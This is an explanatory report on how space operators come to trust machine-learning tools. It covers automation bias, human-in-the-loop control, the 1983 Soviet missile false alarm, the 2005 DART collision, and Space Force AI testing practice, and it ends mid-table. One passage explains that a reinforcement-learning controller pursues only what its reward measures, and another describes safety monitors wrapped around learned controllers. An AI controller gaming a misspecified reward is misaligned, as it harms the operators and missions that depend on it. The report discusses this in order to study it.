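# Operator Trust in Machine Learning and the Division of Control in Military Space Operations

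## What military space operators do and what trusting a machine means

Military space operators run satellites, the sensors that track objects in orbit, and the command systems that direct both. In the United States, many of them are guardians, as members of the Space Force are called. The Space Force became a separate service in December 2019. Machine-learning software, whose behavior comes from data or practice in simulation rather than rules written by a programmer, is entering much of their work. Its usefulness depends on how well it performs and on whether operators rely on it in the right places. Operators may rely on even good software in the wrong places.

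### The jobs

Space domain awareness provides information for most of the other jobs. The U.S. Space Force defines it in *Space Force Doctrine Document 1* (2025) as detecting, characterizing, attributing, predicting and targeting activities in space. This means that guardians find an object, work out what it is and who owns it, and judge what it is about to do. Squadrons of a unit called Mission Delta 2 lead this work. They run radars in Florida and on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and telescopes in Hawaii, New Mexico and on Diego Garcia. A squadron in California combines the measurements with allied and commercial ones in a catalog, which the Space Force shares with the public for free. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Mission Delta 2* fact sheet, the unit was tracking 47,800 objects in April 2025: 11,400 active payloads, 18,900 pieces of debris, and 17,500 "analyst objects", which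 are broadly objects that the sensors follow but whose origin no one has firmly established.

Conjunction warning starts from that catalog. Software projects each orbit forward and looks for pairs of objects that will pass close to each other. It estimates the probability of a collision from the predicted positions and their uncertainty. If the probability is high enough, operators warn the satellite's owner, who decides whether to move. The Office of Space Commerce, a civilian agency, has its own system for coordinating space traffic, called TraCSS. It was still in pilot mode in August, with more than 70 satellite owners and operators signed up, according to Jewett (2026) in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*.

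Satellite control means receiving a spacecraft's health data, tracking it and sending it commands. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021) describe the routine in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*. An antenna receives the satellite's position data, a ground site checks that the satellite is holding its assigned position, operators send up a new maneuver plan, and the onboard computer validates the plan and carries it out until the next cycle. When a component fails, most spacecraft switch to a spare automatically. Operators then confirm that the switch worked and try to find out why the component failed. Satellite control therefore involved a good deal of automation well before machine learning.

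Missile warning crews use infrared satellites to detect the heat of launches, then track the missile and pass on the alert. The Defense Support Program satellites were used for this from 1970 until the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that they detected missile launches in Iraq in 1991, as well as forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which suggests the kinds of heat sources a crew has to tell apart from a missile.

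Finally, guardians plan and carry out operations against hostile spacecraft and in defense of friendly ones. The U.S. Space Force's *USSF defines path to space superiority in first Warfighting framework* lists options that include strikes in orbit and cutting the radio links to a satellite, all at the direction of combatant commanders, the senior officers who command US forces in a region or for a function. Doctrine separates command from battle management, which coordinates maneuvers, sensors and fires within the objectives that commanders have set. Battle management needs no command authority, which makes it an obvious place to use software for sorting and scheduling. But the doctrine's examples of battle management include pairing weapons with targets, so work that needs no command authority can still be deadly.

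### More objects, not many more people

Heinrich and colleagues reported "over 3,200 active satellites" in 2021. *Satellite statistics*, a public count by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, listed 16,810 on September 17, 2026, of which 11,114 belonged to SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation. The Space Force expects 60,000 by 2040, up from a baseline of about 12,000, which McDowell's count already exceeds. It projects about 30% more staff for space domain awareness over the same period, according to Military Times' *Space Force's 15-year vision calls for more personnel, simulators and survivability* (2026). If both forecasts hold, each person will have nearly four times as many satellites to track as at the baseline.

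Conjunction checks grow faster than the number of satellites, because every pair has to be considered. Among *n* satellites there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 12,000 satellites to 60,000 raises the number of pairs from about 72 million to 1.8 billion, a factor of 25. Most pairs never come near each other, and software can discard them with little computation. But the close approaches that remain also rise faster than the number of satellites when the new satellites go into the same orbits.

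In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a paper from a joint group of the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office (the US spy satellite agency), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues judge it infeasible to keep recruiting and training a control room of operators for each spacecraft. They add that the number of satellites is growing faster than the number of ground stations that communicate with them. In a February 2025 Defense One article, *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*, Seth Whitworth, then a senior Space Force official for cyber and data, asked what level of trust would let one guardian review "10, 20, 1,000" objects, but he did not have an answer.

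Private companies fly most of the new satellites, so the growth adds much more work for guardians who track objects and warn of conjunctions than for those who fly the military's own spacecraft. Missile warning hardly depends on the size of the catalog, and the case for automating it rests on speed.

### Trust, and trust that fits

Researchers on automation use "trust" in a narrow sense. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on automation badly, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust a scheduling tool but leave it off because setting it up takes longer than the task, or distrust it but use it because the shift is too busy to do without it. Usage logs alone therefore do not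 measure trust. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues take it to be the system's actual competence, given its authority and the possible consequences of its actions.

Calibrated trust matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and leads people to use automation where it fails. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities and leads people to reject useful automation, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

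An operator's trust can match a tool's average reliability and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a conjunction tool predicts well for dead debris and poorly for satellites that maneuver. An operator who trusts it moderately for both will doubt it too much on debris and too little on the satellites. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't differ between the functions of one system. Trust should also change with the circumstances. During a solar storm, the upper atmosphere expands and drag on low satellites becomes hard to predict, so a tool that was reliable the day before may no longer be.

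According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether the method suits the task) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. That matters because, according to Hobbs and colleagues, people often start by assuming that automation is perfect, then quickly lose faith when it errs. In a study of pilots that they cite, one pilot thought a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off.

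### Why watching is hard

Overtrust at a console often takes the form of automation bias. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* draws on earlier research to define this bias as deferring to a system's output even when the user has evidence against it. Users may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or do nothing because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission).

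Telling the operator to watch more carefully does not work, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation erodes the abilities both tasks need, because manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fade without use. Yet a takeover comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

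Monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm is broken. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

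Bainbridge recommends giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift, or else simulator practice, and designing automation to fail obviously instead of hiding a growing fault. Failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and Bainbridge argues that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because its operators rarely get to practice.

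The argument draws on process plants and cockpits, and not all of it applies to satellite operations. Operators don't steer satellites by hand as pilots steer aircraft, so losing manual skill matters less. Diagnosis still matters a great deal, though satellite operators rarely do it.

Satellite operations centers seem to be difficult places to stay vigilant. Heinrich and colleagues describe crews who work around the clock in windowless rooms and often spend whole shifts on routine contacts with a healthy spacecraft. In the research they review, incidents of human error were 30% more common on night shifts than on morning shifts, and 92% of Predator drone operators reported "moderate to total boredom". Adding a second person may not help, since people watching in groups made twice as many vigilance errors as people watching alone. The most closely related evidence comes from Japanese flight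 controllers for the International Space Station, who had the most trouble with sleep and fatigue on the midnight shift.

Almost all of this evidence comes from other occupations. Heinrich and colleagues call the literature on satellite operators limited and leave open the extent of automation bias in satellite control rooms. Researchers also disagree about whether complacency causes accidents or is a catch-all label that investigators apply afterwards. Lee and See report an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of automation failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, the reverse of what the label would suggest. It seems safer to expect the work and the hours to cause lapses than to try to screen out complacent people.

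### In the loop and on the loop

Suppose a satellite in low orbit will pass dangerously close to a piece of debris tomorrow. With a human in the loop, software on the ground proposes an engine burn, and the command is sent only after an operator examines and approves it. With a human on the loop, the satellite plans and performs the burn itself once the probability of collision passes a threshold, while an operator supervises and can cancel it.

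An operator who approves each burn can use the latest tracking data and perhaps a message from another satellite's owner. An operator who sets bounds in advance must decide, before any particular case arises, what collision probability should trigger a maneuver, how much fuel it may use, how far the satellite may leave its slot, and which neighboring satellites are sensitive enough that a person must be consulted. Human judgment then comes earlier, and no one judges a case that the operator did not anticipate when setting the bounds.

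Either arrangement can leave the operator without real control. An operator with hundreds of burns to approve in a night will end up approving them without checking. A veto is unusable while the satellite is out of reach of a ground station, which can be much of the time in low orbit. Pat Biltgen of Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One that distracted human monitors could make increasingly capable systems less safe. Biltgen's "worst nightmare" is a tired junior operator, alone on Christmas Eve with too much data and the authority to shut everything down. The scenario is hypothetical and comes from someone who works on AI for a contractor, but it follows quite directly from what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring.

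Military organizations already set bounds in advance for people. Under Space Force doctrine, commanders should delegate decisions to the lowest appropriate level and pull high-risk ones back up by exception, because this is much easier than delegating in a hurry once the tempo rises. This reasoning applies only partly to software because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, a human operator brings values, ethics and context that an engineered controller does not come with.

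The degree of automation can also change with the situation. General Michael Guetlein, who manages the US missile defense program Golden Dome, has said that its control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move toward more automation as a threat accelerates (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

### What changes when the machine has learned

Older spacecraft automation follows a script. For example, if the battery falls below a set level, the script switches off the payload, turns the solar panels to the sun and contacts ground control. An engineer can read the rules and test each branch, and an operator can learn them. Such a script usually fails because its author did not foresee something.

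A learned system has no such list of rules. In supervised learning, developers collect examples with known answers, such as thousands of orbital tracks labeled "maneuvered" or "did not maneuver", and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of known answers. A controller tries actions on a simulated spacecraft, and after each action the simulator returns the new situation and a reward. For a docking task, the reward might rise as the distance closes, fall with fuel use and drop steeply for a collision. Over many runs, training shifts the controller toward actions that bring a higher expected total, *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The controller learns to pursue only what the reward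 measures, so if the designers forget to penalize pointing a camera at the sun, nothing in training discourages it.

This weakens process, one of Lee and See's bases for an operator's trust. Engineers can print out every number in the network and still be unable to explain why it chose a particular burn. Trust then has to depend on the system's track record, which covers only the conditions in which it was collected.

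Outside those conditions, performance can drop sharply. Camp (2026) notes in *Space tech* that AI models handle masses of data well but struggle with unprecedented events, which are frequent in space. Developers cannot solve this through training alone, because no laboratory on Earth fully reproduces conditions in orbit and mistakes there are expensive. Bainbridge's warning that nobody can simulate unknown faults concerned training operators, but it applies equally to training machine controllers. In military use, an opponent also has good reason to behave in ways that the training data do not contain.

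A neural network also responds to unfamiliar inputs in the same form as familiar ones, so its failures are not obvious. Engineers can put a conventional monitor around a learned controller to block unsafe commands. The monitor helps with hazards that can be specified, such as flying too close to another spacecraft, but not when the software misidentifies that spacecraft's purpose.

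## The 1983 missile warning error and the 2005 DART collision

In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty judged the alarm false. In April 2005 a NASA spacecraft called DART, flying without human control, hit the satellite it was approaching. Neither system used machine learning; both ran on rules and commands that programmers had written. The details of both cases support a narrower conclusion than that a human should always decide, although people often cite the 1983 alarm for that view and DART seems to support it too.

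### What the satellites saw

The Soviet Union had two ways to detect an American missile attack. Radars around its borders could pick up warheads once they rose above the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to react. A newer satellite network, called Oko, detected the launches themselves and could extend the warning to about 30 minutes. Its satellites viewed the US missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rocket's flame would show against dark space. According to a history of the system by Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, Oko entered full service in 1982, after years of spacecraft malfunctions and software problems.

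Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, one of these satellites was almost 32,000 km up, near the top of its orbit, and had lined up with a missile base in Montana and the sun. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, where it looked like hot exhaust. As more clouds caught the light, the number of reported launches rose from one to five.

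They call this a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did the following year, when it apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same fields from a second angle. Podvig's history attributes the alarm to software problems instead. Both explanations may be right if sunlight produced the signal and the software failed to reject it.

### What Petrov knew

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* 30 years later, he recalled a siren, a red screen with the word "launch" and a reliability rating of "highest". After the fifth reported launch, the alert changed to "missile strike". According to a 2004 interview quoted by The Register (2013), his crew checked the system on 30 levels, one after another, and every report came back correct.

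Petrov had reasons to doubt the alert even though everything on the consoles supported it. He understood that the United States would open a nuclear war with a massive strike, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. He also distrusted the new satellites, according to Physics Today. The strength of the alert bothered him too, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all in those circumstances.

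Other observers told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, but the protocol gave priority to the computer. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, because warheads would have stayed below the radars' horizon for roughly the first 15 minutes of flight. Petrov reported a malfunction to headquarters without being certain, and later put the odds at 50-50. He had to wait 23 minutes to find out that he was right.

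### What is disputed

In the popular version, Petrov disobeyed orders by keeping the warning to himself and so prevented a nuclear war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says a Soviet counterstrike would probably have followed if he had passed the warning on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise contrasts his decision with a procedure that called for notifying the leadership.

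Petrov probably kept nothing from his superiors. The BBC article is inconsistent, since it says he decided not to report the launches but then telephoned headquarters about a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but they also infer from his account that the General Staff was calling him for information, so the warnings may have reached it automatically. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig says that alerts did move up the chain automatically. If so, Petrov contributed a judgment that the alarm was false. It is also unclear whether this was disobedience, since he said he had written the operating procedure himself, and his reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook.

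The claim that Petrov prevented a war depends on what Soviet leaders would have done with a confirmed warning. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) argues that Soviet leaders never made launch on warning (firing before enemy warheads arrive) their main option. The warning network had gaps and was mainly meant to detect a massive attack. Commanders expected that enough forces would survive a small attack to retaliate. According to Podvig, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command that only made a launch order possible, and would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

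This argument is strong on doctrine but less conclusive about how frightened leaders would have behaved in a month when Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Forden and colleagues found it unclear what launch arrangements were in force that night. Still, there were several layers of command above Petrov, and it seems unlikely that his call alone prevented a war.

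### What an alarm is worth

Petrov was right to doubt even a very reliable system, because attacks are so rare. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real warning network. Suppose that the chance of an attack during a given watch is 1 in 100,000. If there is an attack, the system raises an alarm 99% of the time. If there is none, it still raises an alarm 0.1% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

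P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

That is about 1%. Over ten million watches there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which would set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 9% |
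| The prior chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm | 91% |

Better detection barely raises the probability that an alarm is real, while fewer false alarms raise it a good deal. The prior chance of an attack matters just as much, and the sensor cannot measure it. An alarm from the same equipment is far more credible in a severe crisis than in a quiet year, so an operator who knew only the system's error rates could not tell how much to trust it.

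The 91% holds only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. Five alarms from one satellite viewing the same sunlit clouds are hardly better evidence than one. The 30 levels of checks may have had the same weakness, since a working sensor can pass every test and still be triggered by a reflection. The small number of missiles, by contrast, was evidence of a false alarm. If only 1 attack in 100 would begin with so few, and false alarms typically look like this, the 1% chance of an attack falls to about 0.01%.

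Harmless alerts were common in the United States. Command centers held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year over possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). All of them began with a real physical signal, fewer than 100 a year looked like a potential threat to North America, and none was an attack. An operator who dismissed every alert would have been right each time, but would also have dismissed a real attack. Even a 1% chance of nuclear attack justifies waking senior officers and looking for other data, but it does not justify firing.

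### How DART hit its target

DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, launched on April 15, 2005, on a 24-hour mission to find an old military communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and maneuver close to it without help from the ground. It was unrelated to the later NASA probe of the same name that struck an asteroid. DART's software consisted mainly of a timed sequence of fixed commands, an approach the contractor carried over from its Pegasus rocket. NASA withheld the full accident report because of export controls, but its *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* sets out the chain of faults.

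The trouble began with navigation. DART's software kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed and corrected it against measurements from GPS. In simplified form:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

When the position estimate in DART's navigation software differed too much from the measurement, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the primary GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity reading was off by about 0.6 meters per second, enough to shift a position estimate by 108 meters in three minutes if uncorrected. Each restart reintroduced the error, so the estimate drifted again and the software reset about every three minutes throughout the mission.

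The team knew about the receiver fault but had never installed the fix. Testing did not expose the danger because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. A learned controller trained in that simulator would also have had no practice with bad velocity readings. The software was required to tolerate an error of 2 meters per second, more than three times the actual error, but the design did not meet this requirement. Shortly before launch, engineers also lowered the gain, which made the software rely too heavily on its own estimate. Under schedule pressure, they did not test the change adequately. Investigators later found that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

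Acting on the wrong data, DART fired its thrusters far too often and used up propellant. Ground controllers had already noticed irregularities in the navigation system, and they now saw that the mission would probably end early. They could not intervene because DART had no means of receiving commands. Its designers thought that a demonstration of autonomy should work without commands.

The next failure came at a waypoint 200 meters behind MUBLCOM. DART carried a laser-based sensor that initially supplied only the direction to the target. To switch on distance measurement, the spacecraft had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 meters, and it missed the sphere by less than 2 meters. DART could then aim at MUBLCOM with increasing accuracy but could not measure the distance to it.

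DART's collision avoidance software activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact, but it took its position and speed from the same faulty navigation data. At the moment of collision, DART was closing at 1.5 meters per second, while its navigation software placed it 130 meters away and retreating at 0.3 meters per second.

Less than four minutes later, DART began its planned departure because its software had calculated that the propellant was nearly gone, although about 30% was left. Nobody on the ground yet knew about the collision. MUBLCOM survived and resumed operating after an automatic reset, but DART had met none of its 14 requirements for close operations.

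### Whether a human should always decide

Rules on the use of force may require a human decision for legal and moral reasons, but how well that decision guards against machine error depends on what the person knows and can do. Petrov knew things about American strategy and his own equipment that the computer did not use, and he had some minutes to doubt the warning. DART's controllers also noticed trouble, but no one could act on it.

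A command link would probably have prevented the collision if the controllers had used it early. They noticed the navigation problem during the first eight hours, and DART hit MUBLCOM just before the eleventh. They could have ordered DART to back away without knowing its exact distance from the satellite. A veto in the last minute would have helped much less, because DART calculated that it was moving away from the satellite.

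The DART investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors. The Soviet Union's second viewing angle was a similar remedy. Either could work without an operator's intuition, and some of Petrov's reasoning could also be written into software, for instance as a rule that treats a handful of launches as suspect. Autonomous rendezvous was possible despite DART's failure, and the US Orbital Express mission carried it out in 2007, along with autonomous capture and refueling, as Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*.

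People with the authority to decide do not always use it well. In 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews had the final say over firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems, a case of automation bias described in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019).

The American false alarms of June 1980 are closer to Petrov's case. On June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. A 47-cent chip was inserting stray 2s into the data. The satellites and radars showed no attack, and the crews had access to that information. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines about two minutes after the first reading. The full alert took 33 minutes to end.

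That order was easy to reverse, and a Senate report found it reasonable. The command's response three days later is harder to defend. When the same fault returned, it sent its crews to their aircraft again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* puts much of the blame on checklists that had no entry for distrusting the display. Unlike Petrov, the crews did not improvise one. Petrov believed that the career soldiers he served with would have raised the alarm.

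## How the US Space Force tests and admits AI tools

On September 29, 2023, the Space Force told guardians to stop putting government data into ChatGPT and similar tools. By April 2026, its parent, the Department of the Air Force, wanted to become an "AI-first force". Methods for testing AI tools have developed more slowly than enthusiasm for using them.

### The 2023 pause

Lisa Costa, then the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, issued the order in a memo. It covered generative AI, which produces text or images from a prompt, and the large language models behind it. Guardians could not use such web-based tools on government systems without specific approval, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Costa expected the technology to "revolutionize our workforce" but worried about cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules.

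KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* reports that the memo also cited "data aggregation risks", a long-standing concern in security work. A ground station's schedule, a maintenance date and a satellite's name may each be harmless alone, but together they can show when the satellite will be out of contact. A company that collects prompts from hundreds of guardians could accumulate many such details.

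The pause was therefore mostly about where data went. The quality of the answers was a secondary concern, although a Pentagon spokesperson mentioned concerns about their "traceability and validity" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*.

The order affected about 500 guardians who used Ask Sage, a platform for government work that draws on several companies' models. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, knew the subject well as the first former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, but he also had a product to sell. He said guardians had used Ask Sage for six months with no reported security incident, which is weak evidence because people often don't notice leaks. He also argued that a ban would create more risk by pushing guardians onto their personal devices. That argument seems right regardless of Ask Sage's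 merits.

The Space Force eased the pause in steps. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, its own chatbot, for airmen and guardians to experiment with. The laboratory warned users not to expect "instant perfection" and presented the tool as a way to build skills. The Space Force also ran a competition to find uses for generative AI and worked on new guidelines with the departments above it. Seth Whitworth, the cyber and data official, recounted this in February 2025 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*. Guardians found the chatbots most helpful for performance reviews and other reports.

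An in-house chatbot addresses much of the concern about data, but it does not show whether a model is reliable enough to help fly a satellite. Whitworth said the service was still discussing which satellite operations it could automate and how far to trust the software. Dave Prakash, who directs AI governance at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, pointed out at the same event that guardians save no labor if they have to check the AI's work by repeating it by hand. Somebody has to check the AI before operators use it if they are to stop double-checking its work.

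### The 2025 plan and the Colorado laboratories

The U.S. Space Force's *Data & Artificial Intelligence FY 2025 Strategic Action Plan* (2025) has four lines of effort, each made up of tasks with a responsible office and a due date:

- **Governance.** Each field command appoints a data and AI officer, and every organization registers its AI uses in a central database.
- **Culture.** Guardians get AI lessons in at least two of their professional military courses, as well as boot camps and a competition.
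- **Adoption.** Much of this concerns the Unified Data Library, a shared data store that the service wants to connect to the software its squadrons use to analyze orbits.
- **Partnerships.** The service works with other agencies, companies, universities and allies, including on research into space domain awareness and the detection of anomalies.

Space Systems Command, which buys the service's equipment, had until the end of September 2025 to identify a standard benchmark for language models on mission-critical space tasks. Such a benchmark could help operators decide whether to trust a model, because a general exam would not reveal whether it mixes up two satellites with similar names or invents a maneuver. But most of the plan's deliverables are listed only as "Completion", which records whether an office did its task. None sets an error rate that a tool must beat before guardians rely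 on it.

More of the practical work happens at the Innovation Hub in Colorado Springs, where the Space Force has set up TAP (tools, applications and processing) Labs. Louque describes two of them in *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens*. Louque does outreach and marketing for the hub, so the account is better evidence of the labs' aims than of their results. The AI TAP Lab adapts commercial tools for military use. Its users first run a model on synthetic data to see whether it gives the results they predicted. The Human-Machine Teaming TAP Lab then looks for repetitive work that guardians could hand over to machines.

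The hub's researchers are also studying the Bayesian committee machine, which combines several models' estimates as if the models were members of a committee. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is:

combined odds = prior odds × (odds₁ / prior odds) × (odds₂ / prior odds) × …

Suppose a certain type of satellite maneuvers on 10% of days, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three models trained on different data each put the chance of a maneuver tomorrow at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each model's evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so the combined odds are 1/9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or about 99%. If all three models were trained on the same data, however, their evidence counts only once and the chance is still 50%. Petrov's five alarms likewise repeated the same evidence, because they all came from one satellite.

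Louque also assigns machines the work that needs a large memory, repetitive data entry, and forecasting the possible outcomes of an action. People keep decisions about lethal force, which involve morality, law and "the art of battle management". Many guardians would presumably welcome this, since Louque reports that they worry about machines controlling parts of national defense. But the division is less clear in practice, because the AI TAP Lab wants its tools to support battle management decisions and help operators "deliver lethal effects". Forecasting also shapes decisions, for example when a tool shows a commander three possible outcomes and misses a fourth.

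The service also sends guardians to work with researchers. *Guardian Phantom bites off more than she can chew* (Leonard, 2026) profiles First Lieutenant Kealy Murphy, who diagnoses faults on experimental satellites and recently joined a project at MIT on automating space domain awareness. Murphy estimates that developing AI is "90 percent cleaning and organizing data". Knowing what a faulty sensor reading looks like helps with that work.

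### Buyers, testers and operators on one team

Traditionally, a new military system went through long developmental testing before its operators saw it, and the operators then often wanted different tests. The Space Force now forms "test integration teams" of buyers, testers and operators at the start of a program. Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess described them in April 2026 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Wants More Testers, Looking at Own Test Center*. Schiess was then in charge of operations and became chief of the Space Force in September. The teams cover all kinds of equipment, but Schiess would not name the programs that use them because those programs are classified. Meadowlands, which jams satellite communications, is a likely example because the unit that operates it helped develop, design and test it.

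There is some evidence that such teams affect trust. Hobbs and colleagues cite research on aircraft automation in which operators risked a failed mission, engineers a backlash over a poor design, and program managers the loss of the resources to finish the system. When the groups understood one another's position, they trusted each other more, and the operators then trusted the automation more. But an operator who likes the engineers may trust their software more than its performance deserves, so working together calibrates trust only if operators also see the software fail.

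The teams also aim for speed, so they look for an early version that may not pass every test but gives the force something new. General Chance Saltzman, then the service's chief, said the Space Force could no longer pursue perfection when a "good enough" system would arrive in time to matter. Schiess would match the rigor of testing to the risk, with the most rigorous testing for systems such as nuclear command and control.

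That is sensible for a jammer, whose crew will probably notice when it stops working. It suits learned software less well, because a neural network can be wrong without any visible sign. Saltzman also wants to keep improving systems after they enter service, and improving a learned system often means installing a new model that nobody has tested in operation.

The Space Force is short of people to test and admit AI tools. Schiess said that the operators needed on test teams are the same ones running today's systems. The service has about 10,000 members, and its senior enlisted leader told Congress in February 2026 that it needs twice as many.

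### What testing a learned system requires

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) mainly covers machine learning, for which the department considers traditional comprehensive testing no longer feasible in many cases. It leaves out AI that only follows rules written by people, which for testers is "just software".

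If a script switches off the payload below 20% battery, a tester can read the code and see that it treats all higher levels alike, so a few tests around 20% cover nearly everything. Testers can't take this shortcut with a learned model, whose output, the department notes, can change with small changes in the input and depends in complicated ways on the training data. Testing every combination of inputs is impractical too, since just 20 inputs with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second.

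Testers have to sample cases. If a system fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. The result holds only for the kinds of cases in the sample.

The department wants testers involved from the start, partly because developers keep refining a model and partly because someone has to make sure its requirements are testable. For example, "detects suspicious maneuvers" is too vague to test, so a tester needs a requirement such as "flags 95% of burns above one meter per second within six hours, with at most two false alarms a week". Good requirements are not enough without realistic tests, as DART showed.

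Early testers can also influence how a unit plans to use the tool. The department lists calibrated trust and how people and machines work together among the things to test at this stage, because changes are expensive later.

Evaluation then has to continue for as long as the model changes. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 clean cases apply only to the version that produced them. Developers may argue that a new version is similar enough for some of those results to still apply, but this is difficult to show by inspecting a neural network. The team therefore needs a stored set of test cases that it can rerun with little effort, and it needs to keep some of them secret so that nobody trains the model on them.

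Formal methods can cover cases that no one has tried. They use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. A single artificial neuron shows the idea. Suppose its output is

*y* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)

and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The expression is largest when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, so *y* can never exceed 3, and no tests are needed to establish this. Software can carry such bounds through a network layer by layer, although the bounds tend to become looser with each layer and the exact calculation soon becomes expensive. A proof of this kind might show that a controller never commands more than a certain thrust. It can't show that a model correctly recognizes hostile intent, because nobody can write hostile intent as an inequality. It also depends on the sensor readings being right.

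The department calls the guidebook an initial release and leaves generative AI testing and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. The 2025 guidance therefore gave the least detail on the chatbots that the Space Force had paused and the learned controllers it might want to fly.

### Readiness and trust on separate scales

Engineers have long graded technology from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in missions) on NASA's Technology Readiness Levels. Hobbs and colleagues found this inadequate for autonomy, because handing authority to a machine also requires someone to trust it. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels use two scales. The first covers evidence that the system performs correctly, how well its role and environment are settled, the state of its code, and how it works with operators. The second covers who finds its performance acceptable and understandable,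 and under what conditions.

| Level | Autonomy readiness | Trust readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea for a use, with no code | The designer accepts the concept |
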